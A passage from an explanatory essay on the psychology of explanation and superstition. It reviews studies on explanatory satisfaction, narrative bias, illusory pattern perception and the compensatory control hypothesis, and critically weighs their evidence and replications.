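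According to Liquin and Lombrozo, a child's curiosity ends when she has an explanation that she judges adequate. Children like explanations that are simple and general, and that give things a purpose, such as the idea that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. False explanations can have all of these qualities. If adults' curiosity works the same way, a stronger drive may produce more explanations without producing better ones.

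### Feeling that one understands

The philosopher Charles Peirce compared the feeling of accepting a good explanation to turning a key in a lock. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, replies that the alchemists surely had the same feeling. He argues that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence of truth because it comes partly from two biases that affect almost everyone.

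One is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When three to six months had passed, 84% showed hindsight bias, typically remembering higher estimates than they had really given for the things that happened. Explanations usually come after the event, when the explainer already knows how things turned out, so the event looks inevitable. Trout suggests testing this by describing the opposite of a real research finding to a friend and waiting for her to call it obvious.

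The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them give the odds that their answers were right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should be right 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, only 85 to 90% were right. Physicists and economists are overconfident about their own subjects too.

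Trout thinks the feeling of understanding leads people to stop looking for other explanations. The feeling doesn't always mislead. Darwin found natural selection "so satisfactory", and Copernicus wrote that the mind "shudders" at the alternatives to putting the sun at the centre. But Ptolemy was just as sure that the earth was at the centre.

The philosopher de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, objected that understanding still matters to knowledge. The understanding that matters, in his view, is the skill of using a theory, which scientists need before they can explain anything with it and which doesn't depend on any particular feeling. This is compatible with most of Trout's argument. A student who thinks he understands mechanics can check by trying to solve a problem.

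Trout's experiments concerned forecasts and factual questions, so he had to assume that people are equally overconfident about explanations. In the same year, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks, then to write down, step by step, how some of these worked, and then to rate themselves again. The ratings fell, but they fell much less when the questions were about capital cities, and hardly at all when they were about everyday procedures or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil called people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand such devices the illusion of explanatory depth.

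*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. The same confusion could help a superstition survive, since a person who knows how to use a charm may feel they know how it works. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding (2009)* argues that scientists may overestimate their understanding in the same way.

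### One disease or two?

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien with two symptoms, sore minttels and purple spots. One disease would cause both symptoms, while two other diseases would cause one each. When asked which explanation was most satisfying, 96% of the students chose the single disease.

Preferring a single disease to a pair is sensible if the diseases are about equally rare. If each affects one alien in 15, one in 225 will have any particular pair by chance. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers so that the pair was sometimes more likely than the single disease. Overall, 71% still preferred the single disease. More than a third did so even when the pair was ten times as likely.

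The students did pay attention to the numbers, but they behaved roughly as if the single disease had started out four times as likely as the numbers implied:

| Odds of one disease against two | Chance that it is one disease | Chance if one disease gets a fourfold bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 57% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% |

Poor arithmetic does not fully explain their choices. Of the 144, 69% correctly solved a problem that required the same multiplication, but those who did were not reliably more likely than the rest to choose the two diseases.

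In a further experiment, students watched groups of aliens being tested to see how common each disease was. Those who chose the single disease when it was the less likely explanation later overestimated how common it was. Their explanation seems to have changed their memory of the evidence, and they could then have used that memory to support the explanation. When Lombrozo told people outright that two diseases were the more likely explanation, the preference for a single disease disappeared.

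People prefer simple explanations partly because they use simplicity to judge probability. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, found that people relied on simplicity more when they had to estimate the relevant probabilities themselves than when the experimenters supplied them. But simplicity affected how satisfying people found an explanation about equally in both cases, so they also seem to like simplicity for its own sake. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults favoured the simpler explanation most strongly when one cause could account for two separate effects, but under one arrangement of causes they favoured the more complex one.

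In *Causal Explanation*, Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe an odd preference for explanations that don't predict effects nobody has checked. Suppose two equally common diseases would both explain a patient's symptom, but one should also have lowered the level of a mineral in her blood, which nobody has measured. People think this disease is less likely, although the missing measurement is no evidence either way. This preference is unhelpful to science, because researchers need unmeasured effects to test a hypothesis. It also gives an unfair advantage to explanations with no further consequences, such as bad luck.

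Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. People reason this way, but they judge which explanation is better partly by how pleasing it is.

### What explaining does to learners

Explaining also changes what people notice. In Williams and Lombrozo's *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), people studied drawings of eight robots of two types. Sorting by body shape classified six of the eight correctly. Sorting by foot shape classified all eight, but this rule was harder to spot because every robot had different feet, and learners had to notice that one type's were pointed and the other's flat. Some people explained why each robot might belong to its type, while others described the robots, thought aloud or studied however they liked. Those who explained were more likely to discover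 the rule about feet. Those who described the robots remembered more of their individual details.

Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining something means fitting it into a broader pattern, so people who try to explain look for a pattern that covers every case. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* distinguished between coming up with the right idea and judging it, and found that explaining helps people come up with it.

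In 2013 Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder tested what happens when there is no perfect rule to find. They gave people categories in which an obvious pattern covered most cases, so the only way to get everything right was to learn the exceptions individually. People who explained now did worse than people who didn't. They kept looking for a broad pattern and applied it to cases it didn't fit. This happened whether they were learning about objects or people.

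These experiments come close to showing that science and superstition draw on the same capacity. Looking for a pattern behind the cases led learners to the right rule when there was one, and to a wrong rule when the pattern had exceptions. But even that pattern was partly real, so overgeneralising that "young people are generous" differs from believing that lucky socks win matches. The experiments don't show that explaining makes people find rules in pure noise.

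### How a story explains

Keil and Wilson point out that people easily produce long causal stories about why a friend lost her job or why two relatives no longer speak, but find it hard to explain anything by general laws. Stories are among the first things children learn to understand and tell. In the novelist E. M. Forster's classic account of what a story adds, "The king died and then the queen died" reports two events in order, while "the king died, and then the queen died of grief" has a plot. The words "of grief" supply a cause, and the reader feels no need to look for another.

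The philosopher David Velleman argued in 2003 that emotion, rather than cause, makes a sequence of events a story. In an example he took from Aristotle, a statue of a man called Mitys falls on Mitys's murderer and kills him. The murder didn't cause the statue to fall, but the two events make a good plot. Velleman's explanation is that emotions have a natural course. The murder arouses indignation, and the falling statue resolves it by giving the murderer what he deserves. Because the audience knows how the whole sequence feels, it feels that it understands what happened. Velleman warned that people may mistake this emotional closure for knowledge of how the events came about.

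This is one way a coincidence can become a superstition. A spectator at the festival in Argos who saw the statue fall would have found it hard to believe it was an accident. Aristotle remarked that such events don't seem to happen by chance. As with the Azande granary, an engineer's explanation of why the statue was loose would leave out why it fell on that man.

Stories also help people decide what happened when the evidence is incomplete. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that mock jurors in a murder trial turned the evidence into a story, added motives and events that no witness had mentioned, and then chose the verdict that best matched it. To test whether the story affected the verdict, they gave students the same evidence in different orders. The "story order" followed the events as they happened, and the "witness order" followed the testimony at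 the trial. The students then decided whether the defendant was guilty of murder:

| Evidence for the prosecution | Evidence for the defence | Guilty verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The facts were the same in every condition, but making one side's story easier to put together, and the other's harder, changed the proportion of guilty verdicts by 47 percentage points. The jurors still needed stories, because a murder verdict depends on what the defendant intended, and only some account of his motives can settle that.

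Details make a story more convincing but less probable. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and found it in forecasts as well. People thought an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned a thousand Americans was more likely than a flood that drowned a thousand Americans, because the earthquake supplied a reason for the flood.

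Part of the effect comes from how the question is asked. Far fewer people make the mistake when they are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Some people also take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and Linda's description does fit a feminist bank teller better. They may be judging fit, just as people who call HHHHHHHH an unlikely result may be judging whether it looks like chance. But a story is true only if every step in it is true, so a story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 35% chance of being true.

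Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, named the general problem the "narrative fallacy" in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. He argued that people can hardly look at a series of facts without making a story out of it, partly because a story is easier to remember than separate facts. He noticed an example on the day in December 2003 when news came of Saddam Hussein's capture. Bloomberg News reported that US government bonds had risen because the capture might not curb terrorism. Half an hour later the bonds had fallen, and Bloomberg reported that this was because the capture made riskier investments more attractive. If the capture could account equally well for a rise and a fall, it didn't explain why either happened.

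Stories also tend to leave out the cases in which nothing happened. Investigators of a plane crash may find that the crew were tired, the weather was bad and a message went astray. Trout quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who pointed out that crews are often tired and the weather is often bad, so these factors would do little to predict the next crash. To learn how much tiredness matters, investigators would need to know how many tired crews landed safely. People neglect the same comparison when they judge a useless drug by the patients who recovered, and a well-told story makes it easier to neglect.

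### A politician falls ill

If a story makes people stop looking for other causes, they should learn less about those causes afterwards. *Associative Learning in a Conspiratorial Frame* (Kelly, Hattersley and Ludvig, 2025) tested this with a suspicious story. The researchers preregistered their predictions and methods, recruited 276 people and analysed the results of 270.

Participants played a doctor working out which places made a patient ill. They read that the patient, Mr Godo, was an opposition politician in Benin who possibly had enemies. News reports said that a particular place, such as a gym, was making him ill and that supporters of the governing party controlled it. The reports didn't say that anyone had poisoned him. Participants then saw which places he visited on different days and whether he fell ill. He always fell ill when he went to the gym, but on those days he also went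 to one other place, such as a restaurant. He also fell ill whenever he visited a certain pair of places that the reports hadn't mentioned.

Participants then rated how likely each place was to make him ill, from 0 to 100. The restaurant scored 57, while the places in the other pair scored 72 on average, although he had been just as ill after visiting them. Psychologists call this effect blocking, because people's beliefs about one cause block them from learning about another. The story weakened their suspicion of the restaurant but didn't remove it.

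This is largely good reasoning, though it looks like closed-mindedness. Suppose a participant initially thinks each place is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If she believes that the gym makes Mr Godo ill, his illness after visiting the gym and the restaurant gives her no evidence about the restaurant, so its probability of being harmful stays at 50%. In the other pair, at least one place must be harmful, which raises the probability for each to 67%. The participants' ratings of 57 and 72 are a little higher but differ by about the same amount. Their reasoning would have misled them only if the news about the gym had been false, because they would then have missed that the restaurant was harmful.

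At the end, participants said whether the government had poisoned Mr Godo, from −100 (no) to 100 (yes). The average was 10, a weak yes. Those who generally suspected conspiracies were more inclined to say yes, but they showed no more blocking than anyone else. Kelly and colleagues suggest that people who believe in conspiracies may learn in the same way as other people but from different information, which would fit the shared-capacity claim.

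However, the experiment can't show that the hint of conspiracy made any difference, because no group read an innocent version of the story. Earlier experiments with abstract shapes produced similar results. First explanations in general may have this effect, so that when news breaks and nobody knows the cause, people who accept the first explanation they hear learn less from later evidence.

### Just-so stories

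Scientists in many fields have to explain events that happened only once, and they do it by telling stories. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this habit in the study of evolution. They complained that many biologists would take a feature of an animal, make up a story about why natural selection had favoured it, and accept the story if it was plausible. If it failed, these biologists made up another of the same kind, and they rarely considered that the feature might have spread by chance or be a by-product of something else. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales for children, such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots".

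One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. At each of two nests, Barash put a stuffed male beside the nest while the resident male was away, once before there were eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model, and to some extent their mates, the first time but much less later on. Barash's explanation was that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs arrive, because he might end up raising another male's chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have got used to the stuffed bird. Other researchers then tried a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds, whose males didn't attack their mates at any stage. They suggested that females might be scarcer in that species, so that males had to treat them better, rather than concluding that Barash's story was wrong.

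The new story may be true, but the researchers had adjusted it to fit the result. A method that can explain both attacks and their absence has the same weakness as the two reports about bonds.

Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, defends narrative as a normal way for scientists to make sense of their material. A geologist, for example, may have evidence from different places, such as a layer of ash, a change in the fossils above it and some odd chemistry, but no law from which she could derive all three. Morgan argues that a narrative orders such mixed evidence and shows how the pieces relate. In 2017 the philosophers Adrian Currie and Kim Sterelny went further and defended speculation. They argued that researchers can use a speculative link between two well-established events to work out what to look for, so that things nobody had considered evidence become relevant. The more researchers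 know about the period, the harder it is to invent a story that fits everything. They also noted that a narrative can follow complicated changes over time that a simple mathematical model has to leave out.

The best-known success of this kind began in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported a thin layer of clay from about the time when the dinosaurs died out. The clay contained 30 times as much iridium as the surrounding rock in Italy and 160 times as much in Denmark. Iridium is rare in the earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the earth and darkened the sky with dust. This story about a single event was speculative, but it implied that rocks of the same age elsewhere should also be rich in iridium, and that there had been an enormous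 crater somewhere.

Geologists later found the iridium around the world. They also found quartz grains with the kind of damage caused by the shock of an impact, which a rival story about volcanoes had trouble explaining. In 1991 a group of geologists identified a crater of the right age, about 180 kilometres wide, under the coast of Mexico. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others. Nearly all geologists now accept that the impact happened, but they still argue about how much huge volcanic eruptions in India contributed to the extinctions.

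Historians can also test stories piece by piece. The first Tudor king defeated and killed Richard III, and writers under the Tudors described Richard as a hunchback with a withered arm. Many later historians dismissed this as propaganda. In 2012 archaeologists found Richard's skeleton under a car park in Leicester. It had a severely curved spine, several battle wounds and two normal arms.

These stories could be tested without repeating the extinction of the dinosaurs or the Battle of Bosworth, because they had consequences that their authors hadn't used in composing them and that rival stories didn't share. An untested narrative may be just as coherent, but its author has fitted it to facts he already knew and hasn't looked for anything that could contradict it.

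By this standard, some evolutionary explanations of human biases are more than just-so stories. Haselton and Buss's account of why men overestimate women's sexual interest would have been a just-so story if it had explained only that bias. But the same reasoning implied that women should underestimate men's willingness to commit, because trusting the wrong man could leave an ancestral woman to raise a child alone. Haselton and Buss tested this prediction and found the bias. This result supports their claim about which error was worse, but not necessarily their claim that the bias evolved, since women today may have learned the same caution from their friends.

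## Do people who see false patterns hold more superstitious beliefs?

Nearly everyone sees some patterns in noise, but people differ widely in how superstitious they are. If seeing false patterns leads to superstition, people who see more of them should hold more superstitious beliefs. The experiments on agent detection mostly found no such link, but they tested only one kind of pattern, and some included few believers. Other psychologists have looked for the link using coin tosses, abstract paintings and noisy photographs.

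### Coins and paintings

Van Prooijen and colleagues showed their ten strings of random coin tosses to 264 Americans, who rated each from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined). They also answered three questionnaires. One asked about well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance. Another asked about a theory that psychologists had made up, so nobody could have picked it up from friends or the internet. In this theory, the makers of Red Bull put illegal substances in the drink and pay food inspectors to keep quiet. The third asked about the supernatural, including horoscopes and mind-reading.

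People who rated the tosses as less random scored higher on every measure of belief, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation, which is a fairly strong link for psychology. But rating the tosses as less random doesn't prove that someone saw a pattern. A person who thinks fate settles everything might call any string of tosses "determined" without noticing a pattern in it.

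In their second experiment, van Prooijen and colleagues tested whether getting people to see more patterns would change their beliefs. They told some participants to use their intuition to look for a pattern in each string of coin tosses and guess the next toss. They told the others that the strings were random and that every toss had an even chance of being heads. The first group rated the tosses as more patterned (4.0 out of 7, against 3.3), but believed no more in conspiracies or the supernatural than the others.

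The researchers nevertheless reported an "indirect effect", meaning that the instruction increased pattern-seeing, and pattern-seeing was correlated with belief. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that researchers give half of a group thick-soled shoes. The shoes make people taller, and taller people tend to be better at basketball, so the same calculation would give the shoes a positive indirect effect on basketball skill, even though they don't make anyone play better. Van Prooijen and colleagues accept that they can't draw conclusions about cause without a direct effect.

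Salim (2025), in *Replication of Study 2 by van Prooijen et al*, repeated this experiment with 227 Americans. As in the original, people told to search for patterns saw more of them (4.1 against 3.2), but the instruction had no direct effect on belief. If anything, those told to search believed slightly less. The correlations between pattern-seeing and belief were much smaller than in the original, and only the one with the Red Bull theory was statistically reliable. Salim doesn't seem to have reversed the scores for statements that deny the supernatural, such as "Numbers like 13 and 7 have no special powers". This may understate the link with supernatural belief, but it wouldn't explain the weak links with conspiracy theories.

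In 2015 Sebastian Dieguez, Pascal Wagner-Egger and Nicolas Gauvrit had people judge the randomness of strings of twelve symbols and found no relationship between these judgments and belief in conspiracy theories. Van Prooijen and colleagues point out that the strings didn't come from a random generator. Some were as regular as the same symbol twelve times in a row, so a high score for seeing patterns could mean that a person was good at spotting real ones. They also note that at least two of the three 2015 studies used undergraduates, and that earlier researchers had found links between paranormal belief and errors about probability in the general population but not among students.

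To separate real patterns from illusory ones, van Prooijen and colleagues used modern art. They asked 214 people how much of a pattern they saw in nine paintings. Half of the participants looked at the geometrical designs of Victor Vasarely and the other half at the splashes and drips of Jackson Pollock. Most people saw clear patterns in the Vasarelys (5.8 out of 7) and few in the Pollocks (2.7). The people who saw more in the Pollocks tended to believe more, but seeing more in the Vasarelys had no relationship with conspiracy beliefs and went with less belief in the supernatural. The correlations from all of these experiments compare like this:

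| Belief | Coins, first experiment | Coins, second experiment | Coins, Salim | Pollock | Vasarely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known conspiracy theories | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Red Bull theory | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| The supernatural | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.32 | −0.31 |

Believers in the supernatural seem to see more false patterns than nonbelievers do and to miss more real ones. That would mean they are worse at telling the two apart, not just readier to report a pattern, and it would count against the idea that they have an unusually strong version of a generally useful ability.

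Careless answers could produce some of the same results. If a few participants clicked at random to collect their 75 cents, their average answers would be near the middle of every scale. Most people see little in a Pollock and don't believe in mind-reading, so the careless participants would look like believers who see patterns in splashes. They would also look like believers who miss real patterns, because most people see a lot in a Vasarely. It is consistent with this explanation that people who said they knew the paintings also believed much more in the supernatural (a correlation of 0.56), although hardly anyone recognised them. Van Prooijen and colleagues suggest that believers may overestimate what they know, which is also possible. Carelessness explains the conspiracy results less well, because the average score for those beliefs was close to the middle of the scale.

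The other experiments suggest that belief can also increase pattern-seeing. Van Prooijen and colleagues had 228 people read an article about American government surveillance and the 9/11 attacks, in a version that either encouraged suspicion or dismissed it. Those who read the suspicious version agreed slightly more with statements like "Many things that happen in the world are no coincidence" (4.7 out of 7, against 4.4). They also believed slightly more in unrelated plots, such as a faked moon landing, but no more in the Red Bull theory or the supernatural. This resembles Andersen's account of spirits, in which people first learn what to expect and then find it. But agreeing that many things are no coincidence is almost a conspiracy belief already, so it is not surprising that an article about conspiracies increased it.

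### Faces in the noise

Tests using coin tosses or Pollock paintings can't show whether someone is bad at telling patterns from noise or merely quick to report them. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, used signal detection theory to separate the two. Their students recruited 723 friends, relatives and acquaintances, who each looked at 200 grey pictures. Half of the participants said whether each picture contained a face, and the other half whether it contained a house. Some pictures contained a face or house partly hidden by noise, and the rest were pure noise. The researchers removed two of the noise pictures because participants often saw faces in them and, on a second look, the researchers agreed that they happened to look like faces.

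People who believed more in the paranormal made more false alarms, reporting faces or houses that weren't there. An increase of one standard deviation in belief was associated with about 10% higher odds of a false alarm (0.094 in log-odds). Believers were also slightly worse at telling signal from noise and slightly more inclined to say yes, but they were no better or worse at finding the faces and houses that were there. The link between belief and false alarms was about as strong for houses as for faces, so it doesn't suggest that believers are especially inclined to see people.

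Müller and Hartmann argue that believers can't simply be readier to say yes, because then they should have missed fewer of the real faces. Their own figures leave room for doubt. By the formulas for d′ and c, an average participant would have produced roughly these results:

| Paranormal belief | d′ | c | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1.57 | −0.02 | 22% | 21.0% |
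| One standard deviation higher | 1.54 | −0.055 | 24% | 20.5% |

Saying yes more readily reduces misses, but slightly poorer sensitivity cancels most of that reduction. The expected net drop is only half a percentage point, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

Participants rated how sure they were of each answer, and these ratings support Müller and Hartmann better. Paranormal believers were more confident than others when they saw something in pure noise, but not reliably so when a face or house was really there. This confidence could matter outside the laboratory, since someone who half suspects that a face is an accident is less likely to base a belief on it.

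The results were less consistent for conspiracy beliefs, although an earlier experiment by the same researchers had linked seeing things in pure noise to belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. In the second half of the new experiment, they accurately told participants that either one in four or three in four pictures would contain a face or house. People who believed in conspiracies made more false alarms only when signals were common. Müller and Hartmann suggest that seeing so many real patterns may have led these participants to expect one every time. They hadn't preregistered the study, so this result needs to be replicated.

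All of these effects are small. Telling people how many signals to expect had a much bigger effect, raising false alarms from 15% when one picture in four contained a signal to 26% when three in four did. Dolan (2018), in *An altered 'perception of illusory control'*, also reports that highly superstitious people were more prone to causal illusions. Overall, people who see false patterns do seem to hold slightly more superstitious beliefs, but knowing how many faces someone sees in noise would hardly help to predict whether they are superstitious.

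Even a strong link would have given little support to the claim that one drive underlies both science and superstition. These tasks measure how people judge coin tosses and pictures, not how much they want an explanation, and a person could see faces everywhere without caring what caused them. If the same drive also helps science, it should make people better at finding real patterns or make them look harder for them. In Müller and Hartmann's study, believers found no more real faces than sceptics did.

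### Fishing magic

Researchers who study the motive usually identify it as a wish for control. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who lived on the Trobriand Islands near New Guinea during the First World War, noticed that the islanders used no magic when fishing in the sheltered lagoon, where they could rely on their skill. But they performed many rituals to ensure safety and a good catch when fishing in the open sea, where storms came up suddenly.

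Malinowski insisted that the islanders didn't confuse magic with practical knowledge. They fenced and weeded their gardens carefully, and used magic against the pests and bad weather that this work couldn't prevent. His account supports the idea that uncertainty leads people to magic, but it fits less well with the claim that one drive underlies both science and superstition. Where the islanders felt least in control, they had more magic but not more knowledge.

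We may not need a wish for control to explain deep-sea rituals, either. The effort of a ritual is small compared with the harm of drowning, so under Foster and Kokko's rule it is worth performing for anyone who gives it even a small chance of working. Fishermen have less to lose in the lagoon. Catches may also vary more from day to day in the open sea, which would make it harder for a fisherman to find out that the ritual does nothing.

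Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, cite the Trobriand fishing along with similar hints. Parachutists are more likely to see a figure in meaningless visual noise just before a jump than earlier. Baseball pitchers, whose success depends heavily on luck, are especially likely to credit a success to the shirt they wore. Whitson and Galinsky proposed that people who lack real control try to gain a sense of it by finding patterns that make the world look predictable. They tested this in six experiments, each with between 25 and about 50 participants.

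To make people feel that they lacked control, researchers gave them a puzzle with random feedback, so nothing they did affected whether the computer told them they were right. Afterwards these people scored higher on a questionnaire about their need for order and structure. In another experiment, people looked at 24 grainy pictures, 12 with a hidden object and 12 from which the researchers had removed the object. People who had received random feedback reported an object in an average of 5.2 of the 12 empty pictures, compared with 3.5 for people who had received no feedback.

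In other experiments, some participants wrote about a time when they had lacked control, and others about a time when they had it. They then read about someone who knocked on wood before a meeting and got an idea approved. Those who had remembered lacking control thought the two events were more closely connected. They also saw more images in random dots and more conspiracies in ambiguous stories. In a stock market test, Whitson and Galinsky gave people 24 statements about two companies. Two-thirds of the news about each company was good, but company A got twice as much news as company B. People who read a headline about rough seas for investors overestimated how much bad news they had read about company B, and only 25% chose to invest in it, compared with 58% of those who read a headline about smooth sailing.

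In the last experiment, people who had remembered lacking control also thought about a value important to them, a technique psychologists use to make people feel secure. They saw no more false images than people who hadn't done the memory task. Whitson and Galinsky concluded that a "common motive" lies behind superstitions, conspiracy theories and seeing images in noise.

This is the best-known experimental evidence for the drive, but the samples were tiny. Whitson and Galinsky replied that an effect must be large to show up in such small groups, and that theirs showed up repeatedly. But small studies that find an effect nearly always exaggerate it. Their results also look weak when taken together. For each main comparison, they calculated how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as big as the one they found, and the figures were all between 2% and 9%. If the experiments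 had been large enough to detect the effect 80% of the time, more than half of these figures should have been below 1%. Only an additional experiment on conspiracy stories, described in a note, gave a clearer result (0.2%).

Whitson and Galinsky also couldn't tell whether people who lack control get better at seeing real patterns too, which is the most important test of the shared-drive claim. Nearly everyone found the object in nearly all of the pictures that had one, so there was no room for improvement.

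### The same experiments, with more people

Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments in which they made people feel a lack of control. They then measured magical thinking in three, conspiracy beliefs in one, paranormal beliefs in one and agent detection in two. Feeling a lack of control did not increase any of these, and their analysis gave positive evidence that the effect was absent.

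Van Elk and Lodder also re-examined a combined analysis of 55 earlier studies, published in 2015 by Mark Landau, Aaron Kay and Whitson. It had found a moderate effect (equivalent to a correlation of 0.24) and no sign that researchers had left unsuccessful studies unpublished. They found that it had overestimated how imprecise the individual studies were, possibly because of a coding mistake, and that this had hidden the signs of missing studies. When they corrected the overestimate and allowed for the missing studies, the effect shrank to about 0.19, which is small. However, any such correction can only be a guess about what is missing, and the seven new experiments suggest that the true figure is lower.

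*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated a related experiment that Kay had led in 2008. The original experiment asked people to remember something good that had happened to them. Those who remembered an event they couldn't control then believed more strongly in a God who controls the world than those who remembered one they could control. The original groups had only nine people each. The 2019 team, which included Kay, wrote down its predictions and planned analysis in advance and tested 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States.

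Belief in a controlling God, on a scale from 1 to 7, came out like this:

| | Remembered having control | Remembered lacking control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

In the Netherlands the difference was the opposite of the one predicted, and in the United States it was tiny. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that the answers from the Netherlands were about 5 times as probable if the memory task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. For the United States, this ratio (the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule) was about 11.

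The memory task also didn't make people feel less in control. Those who had remembered lacking control felt just as much in charge of their lives as the others did. Some of the events they remembered were probably too minor to have much effect, such as getting a refund for something that never arrived or having a neighbour pay for dinner. So the experiment shows that this task doesn't increase belief in God, but not whether a serious loss of control does, as in a war or a drought.

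The kind of event may also matter. According to the abstract of *Lacking Control* (2011), people who lacked control in a bad situation saw more illusory patterns, while people who lacked control in a good one saw fewer than those in full control. But van Elk and Lodder also tried other ways of making people feel they lacked control, and found no effect. *Rationality and perception* (2015), a Norwegian master's thesis, found that people who felt they lacked control were less ready to report a pattern, and less accurate. However, Van Prooijen and Acker's *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories* (2015) found that making people feel in control lowered their belief in conspiracies compared with a neutral group, as the theory predicts.

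The theory does a little better outside the experiments. In Hoogeveen and colleagues' sample, Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more in a controlling God, but the relationship was weak and did not appear among the Dutch. Hoogeveen and colleagues think that Dutch people may rely more on the welfare state than on God when life is uncertain. The American relationship could also run the other way, since believing that God directs events could make people feel less in control.

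One motive also may not explain even the various unfounded beliefs. *Paranormal belief and conspiracy theory endorsement*, published in 2025, describes an earlier study in which paranormal belief was linked, through self-esteem, to finding life meaningful and coping actively with problems, while conspiracy belief was not. Other researchers have found that people who believe conspiracy theories tend to see the world as dangerous and to think that one person's gain is another's loss. If people turned to both kinds of belief to feel in control, paranormal belief seems to have helped them more.

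It is now uncertain whether a lack of control leads to superstition. None of these experiments measured whether a lack of control also made people collect more evidence or propose better hypotheses, as it should if the same drive underlies both science and superstition.

### Are people who see false patterns more creative?

Someone who sees connections that don't exist might also be the first to notice a real one. Many people believe that genius and madness are closely related, and personality psychology has a more modest version of this idea. Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, one of which is openness to experience. Some divide this trait into "openness" in the narrow sense, which is an interest in art, beauty, fantasy and sensation, and "intellect", which is an interest in abstract ideas and confidence in dealing with them.

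Scott Blain and his colleagues found in *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* that false alarms are linked specifically to openness in the narrow sense. Besides the tasks with digits and emotions, they gave 195 other people tasks that involved picking out sounds and judging links between words. People who scored higher on openness or psychosis-like traits tended to have more false alarms, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence. Because openness and psychosis-like traits also tended to occur together, the researchers suggest that apophenia is what they have in common.

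*The neuromodulator of exploration* suggests that apophenia may come partly from weak latent inhibition. Latent inhibition is the ordinary tendency to stop paying attention to things that have turned out to be irrelevant. For example, a person who has heard a meaningless click many times will be slow to notice when it starts to predict something. Researchers have repeatedly found weak latent inhibition in people with psychosis or milder traits of the same kind. In 2003 Shelley Carson, Jordan Peterson and Daniel Higgins also found it in unusually creative Harvard students. They suggested that highly intelligent people can use the extra material that would overwhelm others. If so, weak latent inhibition could lead to either original ideas or delusions, depending on how well people sort through what they notice.

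Another possibility is that believers connect distant ideas more easily. Huete-Pérez, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in associative/semantic priming*, tested 98 psychology students by briefly showing them a word and then asking whether the next string of letters was a word. People usually recognise "light" faster after "bulb" than after "sock". Students who scored higher on some measures of paranormal, pseudoscientific or conspiracy belief recognised words faster in general, but gained less from a related word. This might be because they link even "sock" to "light" through distant associations. It could also be because people who are already fast have less room to speed up. Three earlier experiments of this kind had conflicting results.

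Seeing more connections is of little use to a scientist who can't tell good ones from bad ones. PsyPost's *People who see patterns where none exist* reports research by Timothy Bainbridge and colleagues, who asked people to judge profound statements and ones that only sounded profound. People high in apophenia had more trouble telling them apart. They may find many ideas exciting, including some good ones, but they can't rely on that excitement to identify the good ones.

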